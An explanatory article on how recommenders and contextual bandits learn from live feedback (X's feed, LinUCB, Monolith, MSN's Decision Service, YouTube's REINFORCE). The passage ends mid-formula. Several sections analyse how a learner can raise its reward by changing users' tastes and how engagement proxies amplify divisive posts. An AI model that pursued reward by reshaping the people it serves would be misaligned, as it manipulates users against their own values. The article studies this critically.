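# Online learning from live user feedback in recommender and bandit systems

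## What does it mean for a system to learn from live feedback?

Online learning means updating a machine learning model's parameters from new data while the model is in use, without waiting for a separate training run. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers in a model that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Most models finish training before they are released. Recommender systems, which choose the articles, videos, posts or adverts to show each person, are the main exception, because their content and any knowledge of what their users want quickly go out of date. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues at Microsoft (2016) report in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* that breaking news changed the interests of MSN's readers en masse. Liu, Zou and colleagues at ByteDance (2022) observe in *Monolith* that patterns in language and images barely change over centuries, whereas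 a user's enthusiasm can shift from one minute to the next. Some companies therefore keep training the model after release on users' clicks and other reactions.

A system that learns from live feedback chooses what its users see and then trains on their reactions. If it is trained to predict clicks, it can improve its accuracy by making better predictions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that it can also do so by changing its audience into one whose clicks are easier to predict. Much of the worry about live feedback comes from that possibility.

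### One recommendation, followed round the loop

The For You feed on X makes a convenient example, since the company publishes much of the code. A person opens the app. As X (2026) describes the process, the system fetches what this person recently liked, replied to and shared, along with the list of accounts the person follows. It gathers candidate posts, some from those accounts and some from a similarity search across the whole network, and discards duplicates, old posts, muted keywords and blocked authors. A transformer (the neural-network design behind large language models) then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this person will like it, reply, repost, click, linger, block the author, report it and so on. A formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

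score = Σ weight × P(action)

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code X released in August 2026, gives some of the weights: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, and −234 for a report. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a report would score 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0234, or about 0.077, before the other predictions are added (there are about sixty in all). Some adjustments follow, such as taking points off repeated posts by the same author. The user sees 35 posts out of a few thousand candidates.

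The user then reacts to the item or scrolls past it, and both responses are data. The system has to match each response to the circumstances that produced it. In ByteDance's Monolith, one queue carries users' actions and another carries the features, which are the information about the user and the item that the model had when it chose. A joining program pairs the two by a key unique to each request. An action can arrive long after its features, since a shopper may take days to buy something the system showed.

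Each pair becomes a training example. If the model predicted a 10% chance of a like and the person liked the post, training adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts a slightly higher chance for similar people and posts. If the person scrolled past, training lowers the prediction slightly. The system then sends the new parameters to the machines that serve users, so later visitors get recommendations from a slightly different model. Liu and colleagues draw this loop as running from the user to the model server, then to the training worker, back to the model server, and back to the user.

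### The working vocabulary

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose what to show or do, based on the information it has. Agarwal and colleagues give the simple example of a news page that shows politics articles to adults and sports articles to teenagers.

*Reward* is the number a learner is trained to increase, here computed from user reactions. On a news page, it might be 1 if the reader clicks the top story and 0 otherwise. In a system like X's, training increases the accuracy of the ranking model's predictions, and fixed weights in a configuration file turn those predictions into a ranking. A contextual bandit receives a context, picks one action and observes the reward of that action only. Its reward can be the click itself. Both accuracy and clicks are measured from user reactions, but they are different targets, and a change in the audience could raise one without raising the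 other.

*Exploration* means choosing actions that do not currently look best in order to learn their value. For example, the news page puts a sports story on top for some readers who have so far seen only politics. Exploration is needed because the page only gets click data on the stories it shows. A system that never explores therefore reinforces its early mistakes, and Agarwal and colleagues stress that no amount of such lopsided data fixes the problem. X's feed explores modestly. It can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around the fifteenth or sixteenth slot, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

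The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts relative to reward now. The learner's training aims at

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward and each later term is a step further off. With γ = 0.9 and one step per day, a click tomorrow is worth nine-tenths of a click today to the news page.

A *myopic learner* has γ = 0, so it trains only on the immediate reward of each action. On a news page, it picks the headline most likely to get a click now. A *long-horizon learner* trains on reward summed over many future steps, so it also counts clicks from readers who come back tomorrow. Suppose a lurid headline gets a click with probability 0.10, but the reader never returns. A sober headline gets a click with probability 0.06, and the reader returns every day to similar headlines with the same click probability. With γ = 0.9, the sober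 headline is worth 0.06 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.60, while the lurid one is still worth 0.10. The myopic learner therefore picks the lurid headline, but the long-horizon learner picks the sober one.

That example favours long-horizon learning, but the same calculation would also credit the learner with every extra click it gained by changing the reader's tastes. Setting γ = 0 leaves that credit out. Engineers who want to remove any incentive to change users might therefore choose a myopic learner, though Krueger and colleagues found that setting γ to zero does not always produce one.

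### Four arrangements that look alike from outside

People say that a feed "learns from you" of systems that work quite differently.

In the simplest setup, the model is *frozen after training*. For example, a news site might rank its stories with a click model that it fitted last spring and has not updated since. Readers' reactions may appear on the site's dashboards, and an editor may act on them, but the model receives no reward in deployment and does not change in response.

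A *frozen model with fresh inputs* adapts its output without learning, though it is easy to mistake for a learner. Its parameters stay fixed, but each request includes the user's latest history, so someone who reads a few football stories sees more football on the next visit. According to the documentation for xAI's *Phoenix*, the ranking model behind X's feed, the production model trains continuously on real-time data, while the public download is a smaller, frozen snapshot from the same process. The download includes a sample history of three posts, about the NFL, the NBA and the NHL, and some 537,000 sports posts to search and rank. Anyone can edit the history and run the model again without changing its weights.

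A frozen model can use a user's reactions as information, but they do not act as reward because they do not strengthen or weaken any of its behavior. Freezing does preserve whatever the model learned in earlier training. A model that had learned before release to steer readers over several visits could keep doing so while frozen, since it would need only the reader's history as input, but it could not get better at steering them.

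Other models are *retrained on logged data at intervals*, say every week. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) formalizes this process. A scoring function R(u, i, t) estimates how relevant item i is to user u at time t, and the recommender shows the k highest-scoring items. Users choose from that list or find something on their own, and the system periodically retrains on their choices. Between retrainings, the deployed model is frozen and receives no reward. But the logged reactions determine how the next version turns out, so reward still affects the sequence of models, though late and in bulk. Each new version also trains on data that the previous version's rankings helped produce.

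Finally, a model may *update continuously*. In Monolith, deployment begins a second stage of training, in which a training worker reads live data as it arrives and the system copies changed parameters to the serving machines every few minutes. This is reward in deployment in the full sense, because people's reactions to the model's choices change the model while it is still serving them. *Ongoing reward provision* means that a system still receives reward, and is still changed by it, after deployment.

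Retraining at intervals and updating continuously differ in degree. Monolith does both, since its engineers retrain it on historical data when they change the model's architecture. A shorter interval mainly lets the consequences of a recommendation reach the learner sooner. Whether the learner can attribute those consequences to the recommendation also depends on the training method, so a system that updates every minute may still be entirely myopic.

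### Clicks and watch time as proxies

A news site trains its recommender on clicks and time spent on the page because it cannot observe whether an article was worth reading. Both measures are proxies, and they can be high for an article that wasn't worth reading or low for one that was.

Some of the gap comes from timing. Agarwal and colleagues found that quick clicks on "clickbait" could temporarily bias a learner towards it, because the slower rewards from other articles had not yet arrived. To prevent this, they held all data back for the same delay before training on it. Good engineering can fix timing errors, but it cannot do much about clicks that don't signal approval.

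Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied that problem in 715 American users of X. The participants completed a standard survey of 19 personal values, and the researchers scored the posts in their feeds on the same values. X's algorithm was more likely to boost posts into the For You feed if they clashed with a user's values than if they matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The accounts people had chosen to follow did reflect their values, so the mismatch did not start with those choices.

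The researchers' explanation, given in Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, is that people mostly "like" posts they agree with, while their replies are often to posts they object to. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the feed seemed to learn disproportionately from them, Epstein told 404 Media in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

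The study was observational and used data from September and October 2024, so the role of replies is an inference. X's later code fits this inference only loosely. It weights replies ten times as heavily as likes, but rare actions need larger weights to affect the score, so the ratio alone does not show that replies dominate. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, provided better support when he responded to the study. He said that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, and that X had since raised its weight for friends' posts, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

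Other work supports this. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered audit of Twitter, found that the engagement-based feed amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other side, compared with a reverse-chronological one. Users said these posts made them feel worse. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set up feeds around their own values, and the order of these feeds did not correlate with that of their engagement feeds. This is a milder finding than the negative correlation on X, but it still suggests that engagement is a poor proxy for what users value.

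Survey answers, like clicks, are only a proxy for users' preferences, since people may describe the reader they would like to be. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that users might still prefer divisive posts after reflection, and Epstein worries that feeds built on stated values could become echo chambers. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), in which young American adults curated feeds themselves, accordingly treats stated preferences as a complement to engagement ranking.

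Staff also keep changing the proxy. According to Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, X changed the weight on a predicted "not interested" in four steps, from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December. A feed's character can therefore change because someone edited a constant, with no learning involved.

### Influence, reward for influence, and a learned policy

Claims that an algorithm "manipulates" its users tend to run together three questions that need different evidence.

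To find out whether a system influences its users, we can compare them with similar people who don't use it. A printed newspaper can influence its readers without learning anything from them, so we can't infer anything about a system's rewards or training from the fact that it influences its users.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* when the behaviour would raise the learner's measured performance. For example, if readers who care only about football are easier to predict than readers with broad tastes, a click predictor has an incentive to narrow its readers' tastes, whether or not it ever does so. One can often tell whether a system has an incentive to influence its users by examining its objective and how users respond, without observing the system influence anyone.

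A system can have an incentive to influence users without acting on it. The incentive is *hidden* if the learner behaves as if it were absent, *revealed* if the learner would come to act on it more often than chance given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually acts on it. Even if a system influences users, it may not have learned to do so because influence earns reward. Krueger and colleagues note that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them incidentally. To show that reward is the cause, a researcher has to vary the reward or the training method and see whether the influence changes too.

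The ragebait on X shows how much the answers can differ. The study compared feeds with the values users stated in a survey. It found a mismatch but did not test whether the feed had changed anybody's values. Angrier users would probably write more replies, which would raise the scores of the posts that provoke them. A model trained on accuracy would benefit from this anger only if angry users were also more predictable, which the study did not measure. A predictor that had only learned that a person already argues with posts like these would produce the same feed as one that had learned to make people argue.

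## How does a contextual bandit learn from each click?

Contextual bandits are among the simplest learners that take their reward from live users. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts has to look for the best one while playing, and each pull reveals only that machine's payout. On a news page, the machines, or *arms*, are articles, and a click is a payout of 1. The bandit is contextual if it also gets some information about each visitor before it chooses an article.

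### Rounds and regret

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, describe the process as a series of rounds:

1. A user arrives. For each available article, the learner sees a list of numbers x (the features) that describes the user and the article.
2. The learner shows one article and receives a reward r, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.
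3. The learner updates its rule using x, the article it chose and r. It finds out nothing about the articles it did not show.

Theorists grade such a learner by its *regret*, the reward it loses by not always making the best choice. Over T rounds,

regret(T) = E[total reward of the best article in each round] − E[total reward of the articles chosen]

where E means the expected value and "best" means best on average for a user with those features. Suppose that the right choices would have won clicks on 5% of 10,000 visits and the learner managed 4%. Its regret is 100 clicks. Nobody can read this number off the logs of a live system, because the clicks on articles it did not show never happened, so regret is mainly a yardstick for proofs and simulations.

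A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of visits, so its average loss per visit shrinks towards zero. A cruder *ε-greedy* learner shows a random article on a share ε of visits and the article it currently ranks highest on the rest. If ε is fixed, it keeps showing random articles long after it has found the best ones, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of visits.

### LinUCB, step by step

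LinUCB, the algorithm that Li and colleagues proposed, explores only where it is still uncertain. The name stands for "linear upper confidence bound". In its simpler version, each article has its own unknown coefficients θ, and the expected reward is xᵀθ, meaning each feature times its coefficient, added up. For each article the algorithm keeps two running records:

A = I + Σ x xᵀ

b = Σ r x

The sums cover only the rounds in which it showed that article. The matrix A records what kinds of users have seen the article, and the vector b records what kinds have clicked it. I is the identity matrix, which gives A a starting value before any data arrive. When a user turns up, the algorithm does the following:

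1. It estimates each article's coefficients as θ̂ = A⁻¹b.
2. It gives each article the score xᵀθ̂ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x).
3. It shows the article with the highest score.
4. It observes r, then adds x xᵀ to that article's A and r x to its b.

The score adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted chance of a click. The bonus is large when few similar users have seen the article and shrinks as more of them do. The number α scales this bonus. Li and colleagues show that, under suitable independence conditions, the true click rate lies within the bonus of the estimate with probability at least 1 − δ if α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2). For 95% confidence, α is about 2.4. The score is then the highest click rate that is plausible given the data. They add that the theoretical α can be too large in practice, and they tuned it on a day of real traffic.

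With a single feature x = 1, every user looks the same and the matrices shrink to ordinary numbers. A is 1 plus the number of showings, and b is the number of clicks. Take α = 1 and two articles:

| | Showings | Clicks | Estimate (b/A) | Bonus (√(1/A)) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election story | 10 | 3 | 3/11 = 0.2727 | 0.3015 | 0.5742 |
| Cookery story | 2 | 0 | 0/3 = 0 | 0.5774 | 0.5774 |

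LinUCB shows the cookery story even though nobody has clicked it, because two showings are weak evidence that readers won't. If the reader clicks, the cookery story's A rises to 4 and its b to 1. Its score becomes 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75, and the next reader sees it too. If the reader does not click, the score falls to 0 + 0.50 = 0.50 and the next reader gets the election story.

The election story's score drops each time a reader ignores it, from 0.574 to 0.539, then 0.508, then 0.482. After three misses in a row, the cookery story ranks first again. If α had been 0, the cookery story would have scored 0 from the start and never been shown again.

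Real contexts have more features. Suppose that x is (1, 0) for younger readers and (0, 1) for older ones. The algorithm then in effect keeps a separate tally for each group, so showing the cookery story to a thousand older readers doesn't reduce the uncertainty about younger ones. If the features overlap, so that a reader can be 0.8 of one type and 0.2 of another, evidence from one group partly carries over to the other.

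### The Yahoo test

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB offline, using logged visits to the Today Module, the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page, where human editors kept a pool of articles that changed hourly. In May 2009 Yahoo had served randomly chosen articles on a random slice of visits, and the researchers replayed a week of that log, more than 33 million events, to each algorithm they compared.

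The replay goes through the log one visit at a time. The algorithm receives the visitor's features and picks an article. If its pick matches the article that Yahoo showed, the algorithm learns from the click or the lack of one. If not, the researchers discard the visit. With 20 articles in the pool, they keep about one visit in 20. The kept visits are a fair sample because Yahoo picked the articles at random. The researchers proved that replay is statistically equivalent to running the algorithm live, provided that visits are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

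LinUCB represented each visitor with six numbers. Five measured how strongly the person belonged to each of five clusters of similar readers, and the sixth was a constant 1. With these features, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks per visit than an ε-greedy bandit that ignored context. That figure is for the larger share of visits, which Yahoo called the deployment bucket, where the system shows its current best guess. The system explores in a smaller learning bucket.

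In the deployment bucket, a confidence-bound algorithm without context did no better than ε-greedy, whereas ε-greedy with LinUCB's features gained 10.8%. Most of LinUCB's 12.5% gain therefore seems to have come from knowing something about the reader. The pattern was nearly the opposite in the learning bucket, where the confidence-bound algorithm without context gained 18.3%, ε-greedy with features lost 1.2%, and LinUCB gained 24.2%. Confidence bounds seem to have helped mostly by reducing the clicks lost to exploration. Each algorithm ran only once on the test week, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

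Replay can measure how well an algorithm fits its readers, but it also has a limitation that matters for learning from live feedback: it cannot detect whether the algorithm changes them. The readers in the log were reacting to randomly chosen articles, so LinUCB's choices could not affect them.

### Microsoft's Decision Service

A working system needs more than an algorithm, because clicks arrive late, editors overrule the software and readers' interests move on. Agarwal and colleagues built the Decision Service to handle these problems for any application that wanted a contextual bandit. It runs as a loop of four steps, which on the MSN home page in 2016 worked like this:

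- Explore: the service took the tens of articles that MSN's editors had selected and chose which to put in the most prominent slot. It was ε-greedy, with a random choice on 33% of visits.
- Log: at the moment of choice it recorded the context, the article and the probability with which it had chosen that article. The click, if one came, arrived later by another route, and the service matched it to the choice by a key.
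- Learn: a program updated a linear model on each completed record as it came in.
- Deploy: every five minutes MSN's web servers received a new version of the model.

With every adjustable delay switched off, the service took about seven seconds to turn a reported reward into a revised model.

#### Correcting for what the system chose to show

The logged probability matters because a bandit's data are lopsided. It shows its favourites more often, so they collect more clicks whether or not they are better. *Inverse propensity scoring* corrects for this by dividing each reward by the probability of the choice that earned it. The estimated average reward of a policy π over N logged visits is

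ips(π) = (1/N) Σ 1{π(x) = a} r/p

where the term in braces is 1 if π would have made the choice a that the system made, and 0 if not. Take an invented log of 100 visits to a news page that shows politics with probability 0.8 and sport with probability 0.2:

| Readers | Story shown | Probability | Showings | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Politics | 0.8 | 40 | 6 |
| Adults | Sport | 0.2 | 10 | 1 |
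| Teenagers | Politics | 0.8 | 40 | 2 |
| Teenagers | Sport | 0.2 | 10 | 3 |

Politics got 8 raw clicks and sport got 4. After the correction, the estimated click rate is (8 ÷ 0.8) ÷ 100 = 10% for showing everyone politics and (4 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 100 = 20% for showing everyone sport. Showing politics to adults and sport to teenagers has a higher estimated rate of (6 ÷ 0.8 + 3 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 100 = 22.5%, which can be calculated without running that policy.

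One log can be used to evaluate many policies in this way. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the data needed for 21 conventional A/B tests (live trials in which random groups of users get different versions) would be enough to compare a billion policies. But the estimates can be noisy. In the example, three clicks by teenagers account for two-thirds of the 22.5%. At MSN, if there were 30 candidate articles, random exploration guaranteed each only about a 1% chance of the top slot, so a click on an article shown there only through exploration would count roughly ninety times. The method can't produce an estimate for an article that had no chance of being shown.

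The method also fails if the logged probabilities are wrong. MSN's editors sometimes locked a breaking story in place. If the log paired the editors' story with the probability of the algorithm's choice, the formula would divide by the wrong number. Agarwal and colleagues introduced this error into 10% of a day's training data and trained a policy on it. The policy's estimated performance in training differed from its performance on clean test data by a factor of three. The Decision Service avoids the problem by logging its own choice immediately, before anyone can override it.

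#### Late clicks and stale models

MSN uses a uniform delay of ten minutes to stop quick clicks on clickbait from biasing the learner. A visit with no click by then gets a reward of 0. To test how much the delay matters, the engineers took MSN data and moved the clicks on two popular articles ahead of the rest. The trained policy's measured performance was then 1.3 times as high in training as in testing, or 1.7 times with a different learning setting.

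Old data also cause trouble because many online learners take smaller steps over time, so the millionth click moves the model far less than the hundredth. LinUCB does this too, and after 10,000 showings in the one-feature example, a single click shifts its estimate by less than 0.0001. This is sensible if readers never change, but when Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and then stopped updating it, its click rate was 73% of a freshly trained policy's on the second day and 46% on the third. MSN's deployments therefore reset the learning rate (the size of those steps) every day. In a replay of one day's data, the new policy overtook the editors' ordering after 65,000 visits, or about a minute at 1,000 requests a second.

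In live use, the gain depended on the site and its previous method. On the MSN home page, the Slate segment got over 25% more clicks than under the editors' ordering in a two-week trial. The Panel segment, which had ten times the traffic, gained 5.3%. The media site Complex gained more than 30% over its editors' choices. TrackRevenue, which picks landing pages for adverts inside apps, earned 18% more revenue than with its earlier bandit, which ignored context. Of these results, only TrackRevenue's isolates the value of context, as Yahoo's 12.5% gain did. The others compare an algorithm with human editors, who were probably not trying only to maximize clicks.

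MSN also tracked sessions per user and average session length, and neither fell. Agarwal and colleagues took this as a sign that clicks were in line with longer-term goals "in this case". This is some evidence that the page was not driving readers away, but it doesn't show whether the page was changing what they liked to read.

### What bandits do in 2025 and 2026

According to Yuxi Li's 2022 survey *Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, the Decision Service won an industry award in 2019 and led to a commercial product called Personalizer. The survey also called contextual bandits a "mature" technique. Microsoft stopped accepting new Personalizer deployments in September 2023, and its *Personalizer documentation* gives 1 October 2026 as the retirement date.

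The American retailer Target still uses LinUCB, in nearly the form that Yahoo tested, to arrange the rows of recommendations on its product pages. Rath, Stiegler and colleagues (2026) report in *Designing for the Next Click* that the algorithm picks and orders seven of 18 candidate rows, such as "Users also Viewed", and gets a reward of 1 for each row that a shopper clicks. In a live test of almost two weeks, clicks rose by 4.9% on the website and 2.4% in the app compared with a fixed order. Shoppers also bought slightly more, although the reward did not include purchases.

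Spotify has used a bandit since March 2025 to set the balance of music and podcasts on each user's Home page. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri et al., 2025) describes the system, which replaces the linear model with a small neural network and receives a reward of 1 if the user plays anything on the page. It explores on only 1.5% of visits, and mostly tries mixes close to the user's existing habits, because purely random mixes put too many people off. Compared with a system that matched the mix to each person's last 90 days of listening, it raised the rate at which people played the podcasts they saw by 36.6% and total listening time by 1.28%.

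*Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) describes a bandit that chooses which contests the fantasy-sports company Dream11 offers each user. Dream11 extended it to all users from May 2025. The bandit's reward gives revenue twice the weight of either short-term engagement or long-term retention. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) covers a LinUCB system that picks among five push messages, and warns that a badly chosen reward can make a bandit work against its intended goal.

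Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) report in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* that contextual bandits are the most common online reinforcement-learning algorithms in medical trials of digital treatments. In their own trial, LowSalt4Life 2, for people with high blood pressure, a bandit decides whether to send a phone reminder about salt when a participant arrives at a restaurant or grocery store. The reward is 1 if the person opens the app within half an hour.

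Bandits also choose between language models. *OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses LinUCB to send each request to one of ten models, with a reward that adds points for a good answer and subtracts them for cost and delay. The router can keep learning from users' feedback, but the version that came second on a public leaderboard in May 2026 was frozen. That version had started from data in which all ten models answered every question, and it scored 72.1. Learning from one choice at a time is slow when the context has 424 features, and versions that learned only from the model they had picked scored between 69.8 and 70.7, about the same as sending everything to one cheap model (70.3).

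Few of these systems learn from each click as it happens. Target retrains its model daily on a window of recent days. Spotify's bandit trains on two weeks of logs. The salt trial updates each participant's rule two months and four months after enrolment, partly because more frequent updates would cost too much. In the mathematics, the model updates after every round, but in practice it may not learn from a round until hours or weeks later, a far longer delay than in a system like ByteDance's Monolith. All of these bandits are myopic, even where the reward includes a measure of retention, as at Dream11.

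### The assumption behind the guarantees

LinUCB's guarantees assume that the algorithm chooses what people see but does not change what they are like. In *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2011) analysed a modified LinUCB in which all articles share the same coefficients. They proved that with d features its regret over T rounds grows roughly as √(Td), so four times the traffic brings only about twice the regret, and that no algorithm can do much better. The proof assumes that a single fixed set of coefficients links features to expected rewards, and that rewards are independent once the context is known. Visitors may arrive in any order, even one chosen by an opponent, as long as the opponent is "oblivious", meaning that it does not react to what the algorithm does.

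Agarwal and colleagues first assume a stricter condition called *stationarity*: contexts, and the rewards for each choice in each context, are drawn independently from fixed distributions. They acknowledge that real applications are only nearly stationary, and only for limited periods. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, offers the rule of thumb that the number of clicks received before the environment changes much should be far larger than the number of possible actions times the number of features. Its example is a site with 100 visitors a second, a click rate of at least 2%, four topics, three features and readers whose tastes stay the same for about a week. The site would receive about 1.2 million clicks in that week, far more than the 12 it gets by multiplying topics by features, so it has ample data to keep up with changes.

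Frequent retraining can keep up with outside events, such as a war or a cup final, that change what readers want regardless of what the page shows. It does not restore the guarantee when the page itself causes the change. Inverse propensity scoring has the same limitation. The textbook explains that it still correctly estimates how a policy would have done while the data were being collected, even if the environment changes afterwards. But it treats the visitors in the log as fixed, so the estimate leaves out any effect another policy would have had on their tastes or on who came back the next day.

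*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows that the usual definition of regret can miss harm caused by the learner's own earlier choices. That definition measures how much better another article would have done today, given how those choices have already affected readers. Suppose a page's lurid stories disgust its readers so much that they click on nothing the next day. The page's regret for that day is zero even though it lost all its clicks, because every other article would have failed too.

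Arora and colleagues instead proposed *policy regret*, which compares the learner's results with what would have happened if it had followed another course from the beginning. They proved that no bandit algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds if the environment can react arbitrarily to the learner's choices. Their proof uses an environment in which the first choice determines every later reward, so nothing the learner finds out afterwards can help. A weaker guarantee is possible if rewards depend only on choices made in the last few rounds. The learner can then repeat each choice for a block of rounds longer than that period and learn from the block's average reward. It is hard to say how long such a block would have to be for a person's taste in news.

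Gonzalez and colleagues faced a different problem with this assumption in the salt trial. A participant who had learned from the reminders to choose low-salt food might no longer need the app and would stop opening it. The reward would fall because the treatment had worked, and the bandit would send fewer reminders. The researchers accepted this because people tire of notifications anyway. But the proofs don't cover a learner that can change the people it learns from, and such a learner may sometimes gain reward by changing them.

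## Which deployed recommenders keep learning, and how quickly?

The bandits described so far mostly choose among a few dozen options, and many retrain daily or less often. The recommenders behind video feeds, music streams and adverts choose from millions of items, and some take in new feedback within minutes. ByteDance's Monolith updates this quickly, but it learns only to predict immediate reactions. YouTube has trained recommenders on rewards that arrive hours or days later, using logs that can be almost a day old.

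### A click's route through Monolith

Liu and colleagues describe in unusual detail how Monolith keeps learning. The only product they name is BytePlus Recommend, which ByteDance sells to other companies, so their paper is not evidence of how TikTok's feed learns.

Monolith has two kinds of parameters. For each user, video or advert ID, the model keeps an *embedding*, a list of numbers that stores what it has learned about that user or item. The *dense weights* belong to the neural network that turns embeddings into a prediction, and the model uses them for every request. The model is usually several terabytes in size, and most of that is embeddings.

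Suppose that someone clicks on an advert:

1. The joining program pairs the click with its stored features. It checks its memory first, then a store on disk that holds the features of requests still waiting for a response.
2. It writes the pair to a queue as one training example.
3. A training worker reads the example, fetches the parameters it needs from the training servers, works out how they should change and sends the changes back.
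4. The training servers copy the changed parameters to the serving servers, which use them for later visitors.

Most adverts get no click, so Monolith trains on only a sample of the unclicked ones. Without a correction, the model would overestimate click rates. For example, if it kept one unclicked example in ten, an advert's true click rate of 1% would appear to be about 9%. The serving system corrects for this when it makes predictions.

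Copying the parameters is difficult because the servers that answer requests can't stop while they receive several terabytes. Monolith tracks which IDs' embeddings have changed since the last copy and sends only those embeddings, at intervals of minutes. Liu and colleagues estimate that if 100,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each changed in a minute, the update would be about 400 megabytes.

The dense weights are copied to the serving system once a day, when traffic is lowest. They are trained on all users' data and change slowly, whereas a few clicks can noticeably change the embedding of a new video. The engineers saw no obvious loss of quality from combining fresh embeddings with day-old dense weights.

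This arrangement probably limits what Monolith can use quickly. It can respond within minutes to a video that is gaining popularity or a person who has started clicking on cookery adverts. But a general pattern in how people respond to a series of recommendations would be stored mostly in the dense weights, so it would not affect users until the next day.

### How much faster updates help

Liu and colleagues measured the benefit with AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked advert higher than a randomly chosen unclicked one. Guessing gets 50% and a perfect ranking gets 100%.

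The researchers' first test replayed a public log of advert clicks from the company Criteo. They trained the model on five days of data and split the next two days into chunks. The model predicted the clicks in each chunk before training on it, so it was always tested on new data. Longer chunks simulated slower updates.

A model that stopped training after the first five days had an average AUC of about 79.4. Updating the model every five hours raised this to 79.66, updating hourly to 79.78, and updating every thirty minutes to 79.80. Most of the gain therefore came from updating at all, and the change from hourly to half-hourly updates added only 0.02 points. Liu and colleagues still recommend making the interval as short as possible.

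They also compared online and batch training on a live advertising model. Online training improved AUC by 14.0% to 18.1% on each of seven days. They don't say whether these are relative gains or percentage points, or how often they retrained the batch model, so it is hard to explain why the live gain was so much larger than the one on Criteo. If the gains were relative, online training would have raised an AUC of 70 to between about 80 and 83.

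The Criteo gain must come from better prediction, because the model could not affect the people in an old log. In the live test, some of the gain could also have come from the system making its users more predictable. If that had happened gradually, the improvement would probably have grown more over the week than it did, from 14.4% on the first day to 15.2% on the last.

### Longer horizons at YouTube

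*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues at Google, 2018) describes a YouTube model that learns from what people do in the 4 to 10 hours after a recommendation. It is one of many *candidate generators*, which propose videos for a separate model to rank.

The model uses REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the model chooses video a for a user in state s, where the state summarizes the user's history. Training changes the parameters in proportion to

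R × ∇ log π(a|s)

The second term is the direction of change that makes this choice more likely. R is the total reward from this point on, with later rewards discounted. If a person watches for hours after clicking a video, the model becomes much more likely to choose that video for similar people. A recommendation that nobody clicks gets an immediate reward of zero.

The model trains continuously, but on logs that can be up to 24 hours old, and it is updated many times before a new version reaches users. Its training data therefore come from older versions of itself and from other recommenders, which may have recommended quite different videos.

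Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten items worth 1 to 10 points and a log in which the worst item appears ten times as often as the best. Under their formula, a learner that ignored this imbalance would show the best item only 4.5% of the time. They correct for the imbalance by multiplying each update by π(a|s)/β(a|s), the learner's probability of choosing the item divided by the earlier recommenders' probability of choosing it. This resembles inverse propensity scoring, but YouTube had not logged the earlier recommenders' probabilities, so a second part of the network estimates them. With the correction, the simulated learner always shows the best item.

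The correction is partial. A new policy may also change which states users are in, for instance by leading more of them into a new hobby, but Chen and colleagues leave this effect out to keep the updates from becoming too noisy. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the correction over several steps but still omits the difference in how often users reach each state, which it describes as impossible to compute in practice. Its recommender also learns only from recorded behaviour.

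YouTube shows a page of videos at once, so Chen and colleagues added a multiplier for a page of K videos:

K(1 − π(a|s))^(K−1)

With K = 16, the multiplier is about 14 for a video that the model chooses 1% of the time, but only 0.0005 for one it chooses half the time. Training therefore stops promoting a video once it is likely to appear on the page, which leaves room for others. In a live test, adding the multiplier raised viewing time by 0.85%, while the number of videos watched fell by 0.16%. The original correction had increased the number of videos watched by 0.53%, with no significant change in viewing time.

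*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the system the "cleanest public case" of a formal reinforcement-learning result in an already sophisticated product, but notes that the system did not run the whole recommender. The ranking model could still override its suggestions.

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) brought a long horizon to YouTube's ranker. The existing ranker scored a video partly by the engagement expected from it right away. The new one aimed at

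engagement now + γ^(gap/c) × predicted value of the next visit

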